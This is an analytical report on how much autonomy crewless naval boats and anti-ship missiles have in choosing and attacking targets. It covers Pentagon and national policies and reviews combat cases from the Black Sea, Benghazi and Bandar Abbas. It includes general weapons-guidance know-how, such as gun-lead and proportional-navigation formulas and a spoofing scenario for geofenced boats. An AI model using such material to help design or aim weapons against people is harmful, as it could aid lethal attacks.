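To judge whether a ship is hostile, an officer considers the label software has given its image, the ship's behaviour, intelligence about its voyage and cargo, and the rules of engagement, which are a commander's orders about when to use force. Software can check some of these as fixed conditions, such as whether the ship is inside a marked area or moving faster than 30 knots. But "hostile intent" is as hard to express in numbers as "ample time" in the COLREGs.

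Aiming is mostly geometry, which suits a computer. A heavy machine-gun bullet takes roughly one and a half seconds to travel 1 kilometre. In that time a boat crossing at 30 knots moves about 23 metres, so a gun pointed straight at it will miss. The software measures the distance with a laser, takes the boat's speed from its track, and points the gun ahead of it:

*lead* = *crossing speed* × *flight time*

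It must also compensate for the vessel's movement. An uncorrected roll of 1 degree can shift the gun's point of aim by 17 metres at 1 kilometre.

A one-way attack craft aims its whole hull. If a ship is crossing ahead at 15 knots and the craft makes 40, the craft must steer about 22 degrees ahead of the ship, because sin 22° is about 15/40. The bearing to the ship then stays constant until they collide. If the ship turns, the bearing starts to drift, and a common guidance rule corrects the craft's course:

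*turn rate* = *N* × *rate of change of bearing*

Designers usually set *N* between 3 and 5. The rule doesn't need the distance to the ship, so a craft with one cheap camera can use it.

After an attack, smoke, a list or a loss of speed may show that it worked. A ship that has stopped could be crippled or surrendering. As marineforum observes, even people find it difficult at naval distances to recognise that an enemy ship has stopped to let its crew off. A one-way attack craft is destroyed in the attack, so another sensor has to check the result before anyone sends a second craft.

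### Four ways to divide the decision

Navies can divide the choice of target between people and software in four ways.

| Arrangement | What a person decides | What chooses the particular ship | If the link fails before the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each target | To attack this ship | The person | No attack on a ship not yet approved |
| Veto | Whether to stop an attack | Software | The veto is lost |
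| Advance approval | Area, time limit and target type | Software, by matching the type | The attack can go ahead within the limits |
| Machine alone | To launch the vessel | Software, by its own judgement of what is hostile | The attack can go ahead |

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (directive 3000.09, January 2023 version) treats only the first arrangement as semi-autonomous. Approving a single flotilla also qualifies, but approving a type of ship does not. A boat ordered to attack a particular frigate is therefore semi-autonomous, while one ordered to attack any frigate of that class within 20 miles is autonomous, even if both use the same steering software.

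A veto's usefulness depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Suppose the software reports its choice of target at 2 nautical miles, and the vessel closes at 40 knots and opens fire at 1 kilometre. The operator has about 2 minutes and 10 seconds to object, or about half a minute per target if there are four at once. A designer can make the veto safer by having the software hold fire if the operator doesn't answer, but then the operator has to approve each target, so it is no longer a veto.

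Influence mines and the Harpy drone both rely on advance approval. Advance approval isn't always more dangerous than approving each target. For example, an hour's permission to attack large warships just outside an enemy naval base may put fewer civilians at risk than a hurried approval based on poor video from a busy strait.

No navy has publicly confirmed a vessel that uses the fourth arrangement. Marineforum lists two Israeli armed boats, Protector and Seagull, that can engage targets "in automatic mode". That phrase could mean any of the last three arrangements, or just automatic aiming at a target a person has chosen.

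### BAE Systems' gun trial

In November 2026 the British arms company BAE Systems announced a trial that included a search for a target and live gunfire. Bahtic (2026), in *BAE Systems tests autonomous weapon control on retrofitted fast boat*, reported that the company installed its Nautomate control system on a P38, a 14-metre interceptor from the Omani builder Der'a. The boat can reach 60 knots. It was not designed for autonomous operation, but engineers prepared it for the trial within a few days.

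In the first scenario, the boat autonomously patrolled an area, identified a vessel playing a threat, and pursued it. In the second, a person identified the target as a threat and approved the attack. Nautomate then aimed and fired Seahawk, a remotely operated gun mount made by the British firm MSI and unrelated to the American USV of the same name. The mount was authorised to fire only at the target the operator had designated.

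The system scored direct hits from about 1 kilometre, while a highly trained former Royal Marine working the mount by hand had to close to about 500 metres for comparable results. According to BAE, the software also used less ammunition and stayed accurate at speed in challenging seas. Live firing succeeded on two consecutive days.

The comparison is useful because the person and the software used the same gun mount. The same error in angle produces twice the miss at twice the distance, so the software must have aimed about twice as accurately. The extra range also matters in a fight, because a boat at 40 knots takes 24 seconds to get the gunner 500 metres closer, and an enemy could be shooting at it the whole way.

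The gun mount is not new. Naval News' *BAE Systems Completes P950 RIB USV Trials with MSI RWS* describes firing trials of the Seahawk mount in February 2019 for an earlier BAE boat, with an operator controlling the weapon. The version tested then had a 0.50-calibre machine gun, a thermal imager, a low-light television camera and a laser rangefinder, according to Janes. In the 2026 trial, the operator identified the target and approved the attack, and software aimed the gun.

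The trial did not test the hardest part of the decision. Software identified the vessel in the first scenario and a person identified it in the second, so Nautomate's recognition never led to a shot. Bahtic mentions no harmless boats near the target, no jamming and no return fire. BAE did not give the target's speed or the number of rounds and hits, so outsiders cannot calculate a hit rate. One gunner is also a small sample of human performance. Aiming at an approved target from a fast boat probably merits level 7 on the readiness scale, but the trial is much weaker evidence about choosing the target.

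### Missiles from crewless boats

Crewless boats had launched missiles before this. In 2021 the British boat MADFOX launched one at a simulated target during a NATO exercise, according to the Royal Navy. An aerial drone from an American ship found the possible target and relayed the information to a control centre ashore, which passed it to the boat.

On 23 October 2023 the US Navy fired live weapons from a T38 Devil Ray in the waters around the Arabian Peninsula, during an exercise called Digital Talon. The boat carried the Lethal Miniature Aerial Missile System, a small tube-launched munition, and worked with crewed ships to identify and target a boat standing in for hostile forces. An operator ashore made the engagement decisions. Fabey's *US Navy USVs fire first lethal munitions in Middle East during exercise* reported direct hits in each of "multiple" firings. If there were five firings,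 five hits would still be consistent with a true hit rate as low as 55 per cent.

At the RIMPAC exercise off Hawaii in 2026, a Surveyor, a 20-metre USV from the US company Saildrone, launched two Joint Air-to-Ground Missiles, which helicopters normally carry. The boat acted on target data for a fast craft that played the enemy, and the US Navy's Adjunct Remote Engagement System, a remotely operated combat system, controlled the firing (Saildrone, 2026; Lockheed Martin, 2026). *Sail-powered drone fires guided missiles in US Navy live-fire test* (Szondy, 2026) reports that the data came from a carrier strike group's sensors.

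The two companies took six months to get from the idea to the launch, which is quick for a new pairing of missile and vessel. Saildrone did not say in its announcement whether either missile hit. It separately described how a passive sensor on the Surveyor, working with a helicopter, detected, classified and identified a radar that stood in for an enemy's. Saildrone plans to put a larger launcher, the Mk 70, on a 52-metre vessel called Spectre.

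The boats in these firings served mainly as launchers, with people or sensors elsewhere finding the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this way of fighting leaves a gap in the Pentagon's thinking about autonomous weapons, because the software that combines sensor data, picks a target and assigns a weapon to it may run far from the boat, and officials who look only at the boat will miss it. The think tank wants the Pentagon's directive to cover such software explicitly. The existing definition depends on what selects the target, so it arguably covers the software already, but saying so would stop a navy from calling a boat semi-autonomous because a program on another ship chose the target.

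### How anti-ship missiles pick a ship

Long-range anti-ship missiles have searched for ships without anyone watching since the 1970s. Before launch, the crew enters the target's last known position, course and speed. The missile navigates most of the way with inertial instruments, often aided by GNSS. Near the expected position it turns on its seeker, usually a small radar in the nose, and sweeps the area. It compares what it detects with the target data the crew entered, selects one ship and steers towards it.

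The search area has to be large because ships move while the missile is in the air. A missile at 500 knots takes 24 minutes to fly 200 nautical miles. In that time, a ship at 20 knots can travel 8 nautical miles in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 200 square nautical miles. A radio update during the flight shrinks the circle, if nobody is jamming the link.

Older seekers choose targets largely by position and echo strength. Newer ones can also compare radio emissions or hull shape. According to marineforum, the crew launching an American LRASM assigns it a search area and one or more targets, and the missile can choose among those targets during its approach. This is harder than homing on the strongest echo because the missile has to rule out every other ship in the area. It also has the same recognition problems as any classifier, with only seconds or minutes to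 check the result.

In December 1988, during an American exercise off Hawaii, an older missile, the Harpoon, homed on the wrong ship. The Indian freighter *Jagvivek* had strayed into the test range, and the missile's seeker found it where the operators expected their target. The missile carried a dummy warhead, but it killed a crew member.

The Pentagon's directive counts such missiles as semi-autonomous if operating procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets are inside the seeker's "acquisition basket" when it turns on. The category therefore depends on the traffic as well as on the missile. If other ships are scattered at random, the chance that none is in the area is:

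*P* = e^(−*density* × *area*)

With one other ship per 1,000 square miles, the chance that the 200 square miles contain no other ship is 82 per cent. With one per 10 square miles, as there might be near a port, the chance is practically zero, and hitting the intended ship depends on the seeker's ability to tell ships apart.

### When the link fails

A crewless boat faces a similar problem when it loses contact with its operator. Suppose a person approves an attack on a merchant ship that is carrying weapons and travelling at 15 knots, and jamming then cuts the link for 10 minutes. The ship can travel 2.5 nautical miles in that time. If the boat has also lost track of it, the ship may be anywhere in a circle with an area of π × 2.5², or about 20 square miles, and the software has to find it again. The area grows with the square of the time, as the table shows for water with one other ship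 per 10 square miles.

| Time without contact | Distance the ship can travel | Area it may be in | Other ships in that area, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2.5 miles | 20 square miles | 2 |
| 20 minutes | 5 miles | 79 square miles | 8 |
| 30 minutes | 7.5 miles | 177 square miles | 18 |
| 60 minutes | 15 miles | 707 square miles | 71 |

These are worst cases. Merchant ships usually hold their course, and if this one stayed within 10 degrees of its course and 1 knot of its speed, it would be within an area of only 0.3 square miles after 10 minutes. But the crew of a ship under threat has good reason to turn, and an attack that relies on the ship holding its course could hit another vessel that has moved into the expected position.

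The consequences depend heavily on which link has failed. When radio contact is lost, a boat tracking the target ship on its own radar can still locate the ship and loses only the operator's ability to change the decision. A boat that relies on target data from other ships, as the Surveyor did at RIMPAC, also loses the target. It would then have to recognise the ship using its own sensors, and the thermal-image program that matched individual vessels picked the wrong one nearly one time in five.

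The operator's approval also gets less reliable with time, even if the boat never loses track of the ship. In half an hour the target could surrender, stop to pick up survivors from another wreck, or sail into the middle of a fishing fleet. The boat may not recognise these changes, and nobody can tell it about them.

A designer can make the boat abandon the attack whenever the link fails. That protects other ships, but it also lets an enemy stop the attack with a jammer, which costs much less than a gun. The designer could instead let the boat finish the attack only if its own sensors have tracked the target without a break. A third option is to let the boat search for the target again, with the risks in the table.

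One compromise is to give each approval an expiry time that depends on the traffic. Suppose a navy accepts a 10 per cent chance that another ship is in the area where the target might be. Approval of an attack on a 15-knot ship should then expire about 2 minutes after the boat loses track of it if there is one other ship per 10 square miles, or about 23 minutes after if there is one per 1,000. The calculation is crude because ships cluster in lanes, but it shows why the time limit should be shorter in the Strait of Hormuz than in the open Pacific.

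Makers' public statements are clearer about operating without a person than about attacking without one. A BAE press release carried by Zawya says Nautomate can work at every level from remote control to "fully autonomous". BAE Systems' *Nautomate Intelligent autonomous control system* lists safety features including an emergency stop, a "lost-communication protocol" and geofencing, which keeps a boat inside or outside marked areas. "Lost-communication protocol" could mean that the boat stops, goes home or finishes an approved attack. Geofencing depends on the boat's estimated position, so spoofing could move the boat across the boundary without triggering the safeguard.

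BAE keeps these safety features physically separate from the rest of the system, and argues that it can therefore upgrade the boat's abilities without repeating the safety assurance. The argument is sensible for an emergency stop, which should work the same way after an upgrade. It is less convincing for an armed boat as a whole, because a new recognition program could select different targets even if the emergency stop still worked.

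The Royal Navy (2025) expects the small boats it demonstrated that year to eventually operate "without direct human control". For now, each has two operators, one to pilot it and the other to run its onboard systems. The boats are for surveillance and delivering payloads, so this expectation does not mean that they will attack autonomously.

CSIS argues that most crewless craft, including USVs, currently become useless or drift off course when they lose their link, and that nobody has fielded a system that does everything from planning its route to striking its target by itself. CSIS thinks Russia has come closest, with an aerial drone called V2U. It overstates the problem with steering, since Seahawk and Sea Hunter can hold a course without a person, but its assessment of autonomous attack fits the public evidence.

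### What national policies allow

Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or request more input from the operator. A boat whose link is jammed can't request input, so it must end the attack once it is outside those limits. While it remains within them, this rule would let it continue despite the lost link. How long and how far it can continue depends on how tightly the commander sets the limits.

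Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before they enter service. The officials must verify, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to ships and people who are not targets. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews.

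Two exemptions from the senior review matter at sea. The first covers semi-autonomous weapons, such as a boat that fires only at individually approved targets. The second covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a deployed crewless vessel against "materiel targets", meaning equipment rather than people. An incoming explosive drone boat clearly counts as a materiel target. It is less clear whether a fast boat with three people aboard does, and the software may not be able to tell the two apart, because attackers have put dummies in explosive boats.

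The directive bans no particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported, and relies for protection on fairly demanding review and testing. Testers must include an enemy who adapts, and must test again after changes to check that critical safety features still work. However, the directive sets no maximum rate of wrongful attacks, so officials must decide case by case what is reliable enough.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The new version must ensure that autonomous weapons operate within the chain of command, according to a summary in the Small Wars Journal (2026). The deadline fell in early September, but the January 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

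Congress may go further. A Senate committee's draft defence bill would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase more closely, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Weapons would have to let operators supervise them, step in and end an attack. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target, and the Pentagon would keep records of failures and near misses. These records would fill one of the largest gaps in the evidence about these systems. A boat that keeps attacking while jammed might not meet the supervision requirement, unless lawyers decide that limits set before launch count as supervision.

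Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its operating limits beforehand, so the policy allows a person to approve an area, time and target type in advance. A British boat could therefore attack a ship that no person had individually approved, and the government might still not regard the boat as fully autonomous.

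Since 2018, China has supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons in United Nations talks. Its definition covers only weapons that cannot be stopped once started and that can learn to change their own behaviour in ways that exceed human expectations. A boat with a working stop command would fall outside this definition even if it chose every target itself. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, there is no internationally agreed definition of autonomous weapons. Two governments can therefore both oppose such weapons and still disagree about whether a particular boat is one.

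## What crewless boats have done in combat, and how much of it was autonomous

Since 2022 crewless boats have sunk warships, shot down aircraft and struck a naval base. No public evidence shows that software chose the target in any of these attacks. In the best-documented cases a person operated the boat or its gun by remote control. In several others the target was a moored ship or a building, which a person could have picked days earlier.

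### Sea Baby and Magura

Ukraine's best-known attack boats are Sea Baby, which the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) operates, and Magura, which belongs to military intelligence. Both began as one-way attack craft. *New variants of Ukraine's SEA BABY Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Annati, 2025) credits Ukrainian crewless boats with striking 11 Russian naval vessels and reportedly shooting down at least two fighters and a helicopter. The attacks drove nearly the whole Black Sea Fleet from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk. Nobody has published the number of boats Ukraine sent, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate.

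According to Annati, a person pilots Sea Baby over a low-latency satellite link. Direct radio would not reach far enough. Sea Baby has a range of 900 nautical miles, but by the horizon formula given earlier for radar, an antenna on a 50-metre hill has a line of sight of only about 18 nautical miles to an antenna one metre above the water.

The delay on the link also matters. A satellite in geostationary orbit is about 36,000 kilometres up, so a picture from the boat and the operator's command in reply take about half a second in total to travel. A boat at 40 knots covers 10 metres in that time. With a satellite 550 kilometres up, the travel time drops below a hundredth of a second. The equipment adds some delay, but the link is still quick enough for an operator to steer the boat into a moving ship.

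On 1 February 2024 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Magura V5 boats had sunk the Russian missile corvette *Ivanovets*, and released footage from cameras on the boats. A boat that explodes destroys its own recordings, so the boats must have sent the footage of their final approach by radio. The footage is good evidence that the radio link worked, but it doesn't prove that a person was steering, because software can steer while an operator watches.

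Later Maguras carried heat-seeking missiles to attack aircraft. These missiles steer themselves after launch, so part of each attack was automatic. But heat-seeking guidance is decades old and can't distinguish enemy aircraft from others, so someone has to identify the target before firing.

Sea Baby boats with machine guns fought Russian helicopters and patrol boats near Crimea in December 2024. Naval News' *Ukraine unveils Sea Baby USV armed with rockets and machine gun* reports that the Sea Babies "successfully engaged" them, which needn't mean that they destroyed any. Annati describes a Sea Baby from that month's fighting whose machine gun had a sight that could not detect or track targets by itself, so a person must have done both.

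The SBU's accounts of its attacks can be doubtful. It said that the new rocket and gun versions of Sea Baby took part in the June 2025 attack on the Kerch Bridge, which links Russia to occupied Crimea, but Annati thinks the evidence suggests that divers or underwater drones placed explosive charges. Neither account is evidence of how well crewless vessels recognise targets, because a bridge doesn't move.

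### "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting"

The SBU showed journalists an upgraded Sea Baby in October 2025. According to Blackburn in *Ukraine unveils upgraded 'Sea Baby' drone*, Brigadier General Ivan Lukashevych said that it had "AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting systems". Blackburn also describes operators controlling the boats from a bank of screens in a van. The Bangladeshi news agency UNB also reports the AI and the remote piloting, but both articles draw on the Associated Press's account of the same demonstration, so neither independently confirms the other.

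The two descriptions don't contradict each other. Software could mark a ship on the screen as friendly while the operator steers and decides whether to attack. It could also stop the gun from firing at a ship it recognises as friendly. A much more ambitious system could pick out an enemy and attack without an operator's approval. The SBU has not said which of these it meant. Annati describes the gun version as having a sight that detects, recognises and automatically tracks targets, and a computer that calculates where to aim. That sounds like an aid for a gunner, though the same parts could be used in an autonomous weapon.

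Traditional friend-or-foe equipment sends a coded radio query, and a friendly craft sends a coded reply. A missing reply shows only that the other craft has no working equipment of the right kind, and a merchant ship wouldn't reply either. Image recognition can identify a ship's type, but the type often doesn't reveal which side the ship is on. The SBU hasn't published an error rate for whatever method it uses. Lukashevych's statement is reasonable evidence that Sea Baby carries some recognition software, but very weak evidence that the software selects targets.

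### Fights between crewless boats

Ukraine's navy announced on 12 September 2026 that one of its Sargan-3000 boats had sunk a Russian attack boat in the Black Sea. Sutton (2026), in *World’s First Naval Drone Duel Results In Ukrainian Success*, identified the Russian boat as an improved Zafir, a small, agile explosive craft. The Sargan carried a 12.7-millimetre machine gun on a remote weapon station.

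Military intelligence had found the Russian boat. The Sargan opened fire from about 1 kilometre, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Первый в истории бой морских дронов* (2026), a Russian-language report by Ukrainian investigative journalists. When the Russian boat tried to escape, the Sargan's operator stopped it by hitting its communication antennas, then sank it at close range.

The Russian boat probably depended on its operator, because a boat following a stored route could have carried on without its antennas. But the bullets may have damaged its engine, or its software may have stopped it when the link failed.

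Some coverage made the fight sound more autonomous than it was by crediting the boats with work that people did. One headline for *Ukraine's Sargan-3000 turned a remote weapon turret into the key weapon* (Udinmwen, 2026) called it a battle between "two autonomous naval drones". *The first USV duel* (Ozberk, 2026) reported that the Sargan detected the Russian boat, but left out that the intelligence service had found it first.

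The Sargan's other gunfights also involved human operators. Militarnyi's *Sargan 3000 Naval Drone Destroys Second Russian USV Using RWS* (2026) reported in November that Navy operators had found and destroyed a second Russian boat at night. In *Sea drone vs. air drone*, Vivdych (2026) called it "operator against operator" when the remote-controlled gun shot down a Shahed, an explosive aerial drone that a Russian operator was steering by radio.

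A Sargan also sank the Russian patrol ship *Izumrud* in July, according to Zoria (2026) in *The drone boat type that sank Russian patrol ship Izumrud*. In *Saronic pitches Corsair USV to the ADF*, Blenkin (2026) says a Ukrainian boat sank a ship docked at Gelendzhik that month, which seems to be the same sinking.

### Two Russian ships at Benghazi

On 22 November 2026 Ukrainian boats attacked the Russian corvette *Merkury* at its berth in Benghazi, Libya, and the Russian cargo ship *Angara* outside the port. Satellite pictures in *Ukraine's Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) show the corvette capsized. President Zelenskyy confirmed the day after the attack that Ukraine was responsible (Höller, 2026, *Ukraine confirms it sank Russian corvette in Libyan port*). In *Ukrainian USV Linked To Attack On Russian warship Identified*, Sutton (2026)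 concluded from a photograph of a disabled boat that the attackers belonged to the Sargan-3000 family, which the SBU calls Sea Baby II.

Accounts conflict on how the boats were launched. The SBU said that a mothership released seven boats at sea. Libyan military officials said that the boats came from a Ukrainian-run base in western Libya (Magdy, 2026, *Suspected Ukrainian sea drones hit Russian warship at Benghazi naval base*). Altman and Rogoway (2026, *Did Ukraine Use A Mothership To Launch Its Sea Drone Attack*) think a mothership is more likely than not, but note that the SBU would have good reason to mislead people about it.

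The number of boats is a little clearer. PBS News' *Zelenskyy hails Ukraine's attack on a Russian warship* (2026) also gives Zelenskyy's figure as seven. The Libyan officials said that defenders destroyed at least four boats and that two hit the corvette. If one more hit the *Angara*, that would account for all seven, three of which got through. With so few boats, the underlying chance of getting through could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 82 per cent. A Libyan television channel claimed that defenders destroyed at least 12 others, which can't be right if Ukraine sent only seven.

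The *Merkury* attack needed little target recognition by software. The ship was about 105 metres long, and a satellite had photographed it in port the day before, so an officer could have chosen the ship and the berth before launch. The boats still had to steer through the harbour entrance to the right quay, which is difficult for either a person or a program.

The attack on the *Angara* is more interesting because the ship was at sea. The SBU said that its boats "located the targets, and struck them", which could mean that recognition software found the targets or that an operator did, using a camera. The published video includes the view from a boat closing on the ship's stern, so that boat probably had a link too.

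Outsiders had trouble identifying the *Angara* even with pictures. Early reports named it as the *Ascalon*, a similar-looking Russian cargo ship, and local media described a Maltese-flagged commercial vessel. Software that identified ships by hull shape would have had the same problem. As with the cargo ship *Sparta IV*, the justification for attacking the *Angara* was its record of carrying Russian military equipment, not its appearance.

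Finnish officials confirmed another attack, on a Russian corvette in the Gulf of Finland on 11 November. Too little is publicly known about the attack to use it as evidence for or against autonomy.

### The American Corsairs

The Corsair first drew wide attention for a rescue. An American Apache helicopter came down off Oman on 8 June 2026, and a Corsair reached the scene about two hours later, according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026). President Trump said Iranian forces had shot it down (TWZ's *This Is The Corsair Drone Boat That Plucked The Downed Apache Crew*). The boat carried the two crew members to another point on the water, where a helicopter hoisted them up (Inside Unmanned Systems' *Navy’s Saronic Corsair USV Conducts First Drone Rescue at Sea*).

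DefenseScoop (2026) called the rescue the US military's first publicised use of "an autonomous surface vessel" to locate and retrieve aircrew in a war. The military spokesman it quoted said only that Task Force 59, the Navy's drone unit in the region, operated the boat. Nobody has explained how the boat found the crew or who steered it towards them. Detection software often misses swimmers, so a careful commander would have kept a person watching the camera for the last few hundred metres.

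Five weeks later, on 12 July, the Navy used three boats of the same type, the Corsair, to attack a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. The Corsair is 24 feet long and can carry 1,000 pounds at up to 35 knots (Barrett, 2026, *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*). US Central Command called the attack the first American use of sea drones in combat. Fabey's *US forces use USVs for first combat operations* relies on the same announcement, as do most accounts of the strike.

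The target was fixed, so the boats did not have to choose among ships. Blenkin describes a small submarine beneath a ship-lift crane on the jetty that the boats hit. Planners could have marked that spot on a satellite picture. Reaching it may have been harder, because jamming of satellite navigation was widespread around the strait. A boat that relied on dead reckoning for its last 10 nautical miles, with an error of 1 per cent, would arrive about 185 metres off. To correct that error, it would need a jam-resistant receiver, or an operator or program that could find the jetty by camera.

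Central Command hasn't said which of these the Corsairs used. *U.S. Employs Armed Surface Drones In Combat For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a 25-second video in which the three boats approach "independently", which could mean without an operator or just on separate courses. The video includes the view from one boat on its final approach, so at least that boat had a data link.

Crissy (2026) calls the boats autonomous in the headline *US deploys autonomous ‘suicide boats’ in combat for first time*, which is more than the public evidence supports. A person apparently chose the facility, so even if software steered all three boats the whole way, the attack would show autonomous navigation in combat, which would be an achievement, but not autonomous attack.

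### Russian, Houthi, Iranian and Chinese boats

Russia uses the Zafir against Ukrainian ports and naval vessels, mostly around Odesa. Sutton reports that it has helped destroy several Ukrainian vessels. Geran-type aerial drones, Russia's version of the Shahed, fly with the boats. They carry cameras that operators can point, and they can relay the boats' radio signals.

The relay is useful because it flies high. A drone at 1,000 metres has a line of sight to a boat's antenna out to about 70 nautical miles, roughly four times as far as the hilltop antenna in the earlier example. The relay is good evidence that Russian operators control or at least supervise these boats. Ukraine can cut the link by jamming the signal or shooting down the Geran.

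The Houthis used explosive boats before either side in the Black Sea did. In January 2017 one hit the Saudi frigate *Al Madinah*, and the American admiral in the region concluded that it was remotely controlled. In June 2024 another hit the merchant ship *Tutor* in the Red Sea. A crew member died and the ship later sank. The public record doesn't establish how the Houthis guided that boat.

Iranian USVs appeared to be laying mines when American aircraft destroyed them in late 2026, and nobody has said publicly whether a person or software was steering them. China displayed crewless boats and large UUVs at a parade in Beijing in September 2025, which is evidence that the hardware exists but gives almost no information about its software. No attack by a Chinese crewless boat has been publicly confirmed.

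### Who or what made each decision

"Undisclosed" in the table means no public account establishes the answer. The last column rates the evidence about control separately from the evidence that the attack happened.

| Operation | Navigation | Target selection | Approval | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magura boats sink *Ivanovets*, February 2024 | Probably remote | Probably operators | Undisclosed | Attack: strong. Control: moderate, from onboard video |
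| Sea Baby gunfights, December 2024 | Remote | Operators, as the sight described had no automatic detection | Probably the operators | Attack: moderate. Control: moderate |
| Corsairs strike Bandar Abbas, July 2026 | Undisclosed | Fixed site, apparently chosen by people | Undisclosed | Attack: strong. Control: weak |
| Sargan sinks *Izumrud*, July 2026 | Undisclosed | Apparently a docked ship, easy to choose in advance | Undisclosed | Attack: moderate. Control: weak |
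| Sargan gunfights with Russian boats, September and November 2026 | Probably remote | Military intelligence or navy operators | Operator fired | Attack: strong. Control: fairly strong |
| *Merkury* at Benghazi, November 2026 | Probably remote | Moored ship, easy to choose in advance | Undisclosed | Attack: strong. Control: moderate |
| *Angara* off Benghazi, November 2026 | Probably remote | Probably people, using intelligence | Undisclosed | Attack: strong. Control: weak to moderate |
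| Russian boats around Odesa | Probably remote, through aerial drones | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Attacks: moderate. Control: moderate |
| Houthi boat hits *Tutor*, June 2024 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Attack: strong. Control: weak |

The approval column has the most gaps because navies rarely publish who authorised a strike or how much that person knew at the time. An operator who fires a weapon has clearly approved the shot, but an officer who never saw the video could have ordered the sinking of a particular corvette hours earlier.

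A sunk ship is evidence that a boat arrived with enough explosive. It says little about recognition, because an attacker can make up for unreliable boats by sending more of them. If each boat has a three-in-seven chance of getting through, as at Benghazi, and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one of five gets through is:

1 − (4/7)⁵ ≈ 94 per cent

Weak defences also help the attacker. Altman and Rogoway point out that Benghazi had none of the floating barriers that Russia installed at its own harbours after earlier attacks. Libya used a line of small boats to close off the damaged part of the port, but only after the attack.

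None of the operations above has a record showing that a boat recognized its target autonomously. Such a record would have to show that the boat had no working link and several ships within reach, and include a log of its software choosing only the right one. Even then, a single success would be weak evidence, since a program choosing at random among four ships would be right a quarter of the time.

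That doesn't rule out some autonomy. Jamming is heaviest near defended ports, so Ukraine has a strong reason to let software take over for the last stretch once an operator has selected a ship. Ukraine may well do this already. It would be a semi-autonomous attack under the Pentagon's definition, because a person would still have chosen the target.

### Why the public record is thin

Much of the secrecy is sensible. A navy that revealed which communications link its boats use, or what the boats do when they lose it, would help the enemy jam them. Ukraine also benefits if Russia has to guess where the next boats will come from.

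Sales and fundraising, however, give people a reason to exaggerate how autonomous the boats are. Public donations pay for part of the Sea Baby programme, and Ukraine has been preparing to export sea drones. Lukashevych told reporters that the demonstration could show Ukrainians "the most effective use of the money" they had donated. Saronic was already offering the Corsair to Australia, and in a statement about Bandar Abbas the company promised more "autonomous maritime systems". Neither Lukashevych nor Saronic had much reason to emphasise the role of human operators. This is a reason to discount vague claims about AI, though not confirmed hits.

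Edited footage leaves other gaps. The SBU's video from Benghazi cuts away as a third boat seems to approach the *Merkury*, so viewers can't tell whether it hit. Central Command's video ends before the damage is visible. Blenkin's article notes this but opens by reporting that the Corsairs destroyed the submarine. Governments also choose which attacks to publish, and they are unlikely to release footage of a boat that ran aground or attacked the wrong ship.

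A boat closing on a ship can look the same whether an operator or software is steering it, so even an uncut video from the bow would not show which it was. A record of commands and link failures would, but no navy has released one for any of these attacks.

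## How errors turn into accidents, and whether supervision catches them

An error aboard a crewless vessel harms someone only if no later check catches it. If software labels a fishing boat as a warship, the boat is safe until a person or program approves an attack on it. Navies have published few records of such errors on crewless boats. The best-documented cases come from crewed warships with automated defences, where official investigators could question the crew and study the recorded data.

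### A false position

Suppose an armed boat patrols 3 nautical miles outside a neutral country's territorial waters, with advance approval to attack enemy patrol craft inside a marked area. Somebody spoofs its GNSS signal so that its reported position drifts out to sea at half a knot. The autopilot corrects by steering slightly towards the coast. After eight hours the boat is 4 nautical miles closer to land than its chart shows, and 1 mile inside neutral waters. The geofence uses the same false position, so it doesn't stop the boat. If a neutral patrol craft similar in design to the enemy's comes past, the software may match it to the approved type and attack.

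Software that compared the boat's dead-reckoned position with its satellite position could not distinguish this kind of spoofing from a current. At 10 knots the boat covers 80 miles in eight hours, so an error of 4 miles is five times what a 1 per cent error in distance would produce. But a half-knot current would also push the boat 4 miles off course in that time. A Doppler log could distinguish the two, if the boat had one and the water was shallow enough.

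Radar could also expose the error by picking up the coast, but only if the coast is high enough. An antenna 2 metres above the water can detect a 100-metre cliff from about 25 miles and a 5-metre shore from only about 8. Off a low coast, the boat would cross a 12-mile limit before its radar showed any land. A supervisor ashore would see the same false position on a map, and would notice the problem only by comparing the boat's radar or camera picture with the chart.

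No public account shows spoofing leading an armed boat to attack the wrong ship. The closest case is a Ukrainian boat that exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța on 5 June 2026. Ukraine's navy said Russian electronic warfare had made it lose control of the boat, which then drifted towards Romania (Ernst, 2026, *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania’s Constanța port triggers fresh tensions*). The boat ended up a few hundred metres from an oil terminal, which led to speculation that it had automated targeting for Russian energy sites (The Maritime Executive, 2026, *Ukraine Blames Jamming as Drone Strays into Romanian Port and Explodes*). Its location is weak evidence of targeting, because a boat that drifts into a major oil port can easily stop near a terminal by chance.

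### A false label and a hurried operator

In ordinary traffic, most of the ships that recognition software flags as hostile may be harmless, so much of an operator's job is to reject false alarms. The software in the earlier example flagged about two hostile vessels and four harmless ones out of 200. Suppose an operator approves attacks on 95 per cent of the flagged hostile vessels and rejects 90 per cent of the harmless ones. About 82 per cent of the approved attacks would then be on hostile vessels. If haste lowered the rejection rate to 50 per cent, only about 48 per cent of approved attacks would be on hostile vessels. The operator usually judges from the same image as the software, so a misleading image may well deceive both.

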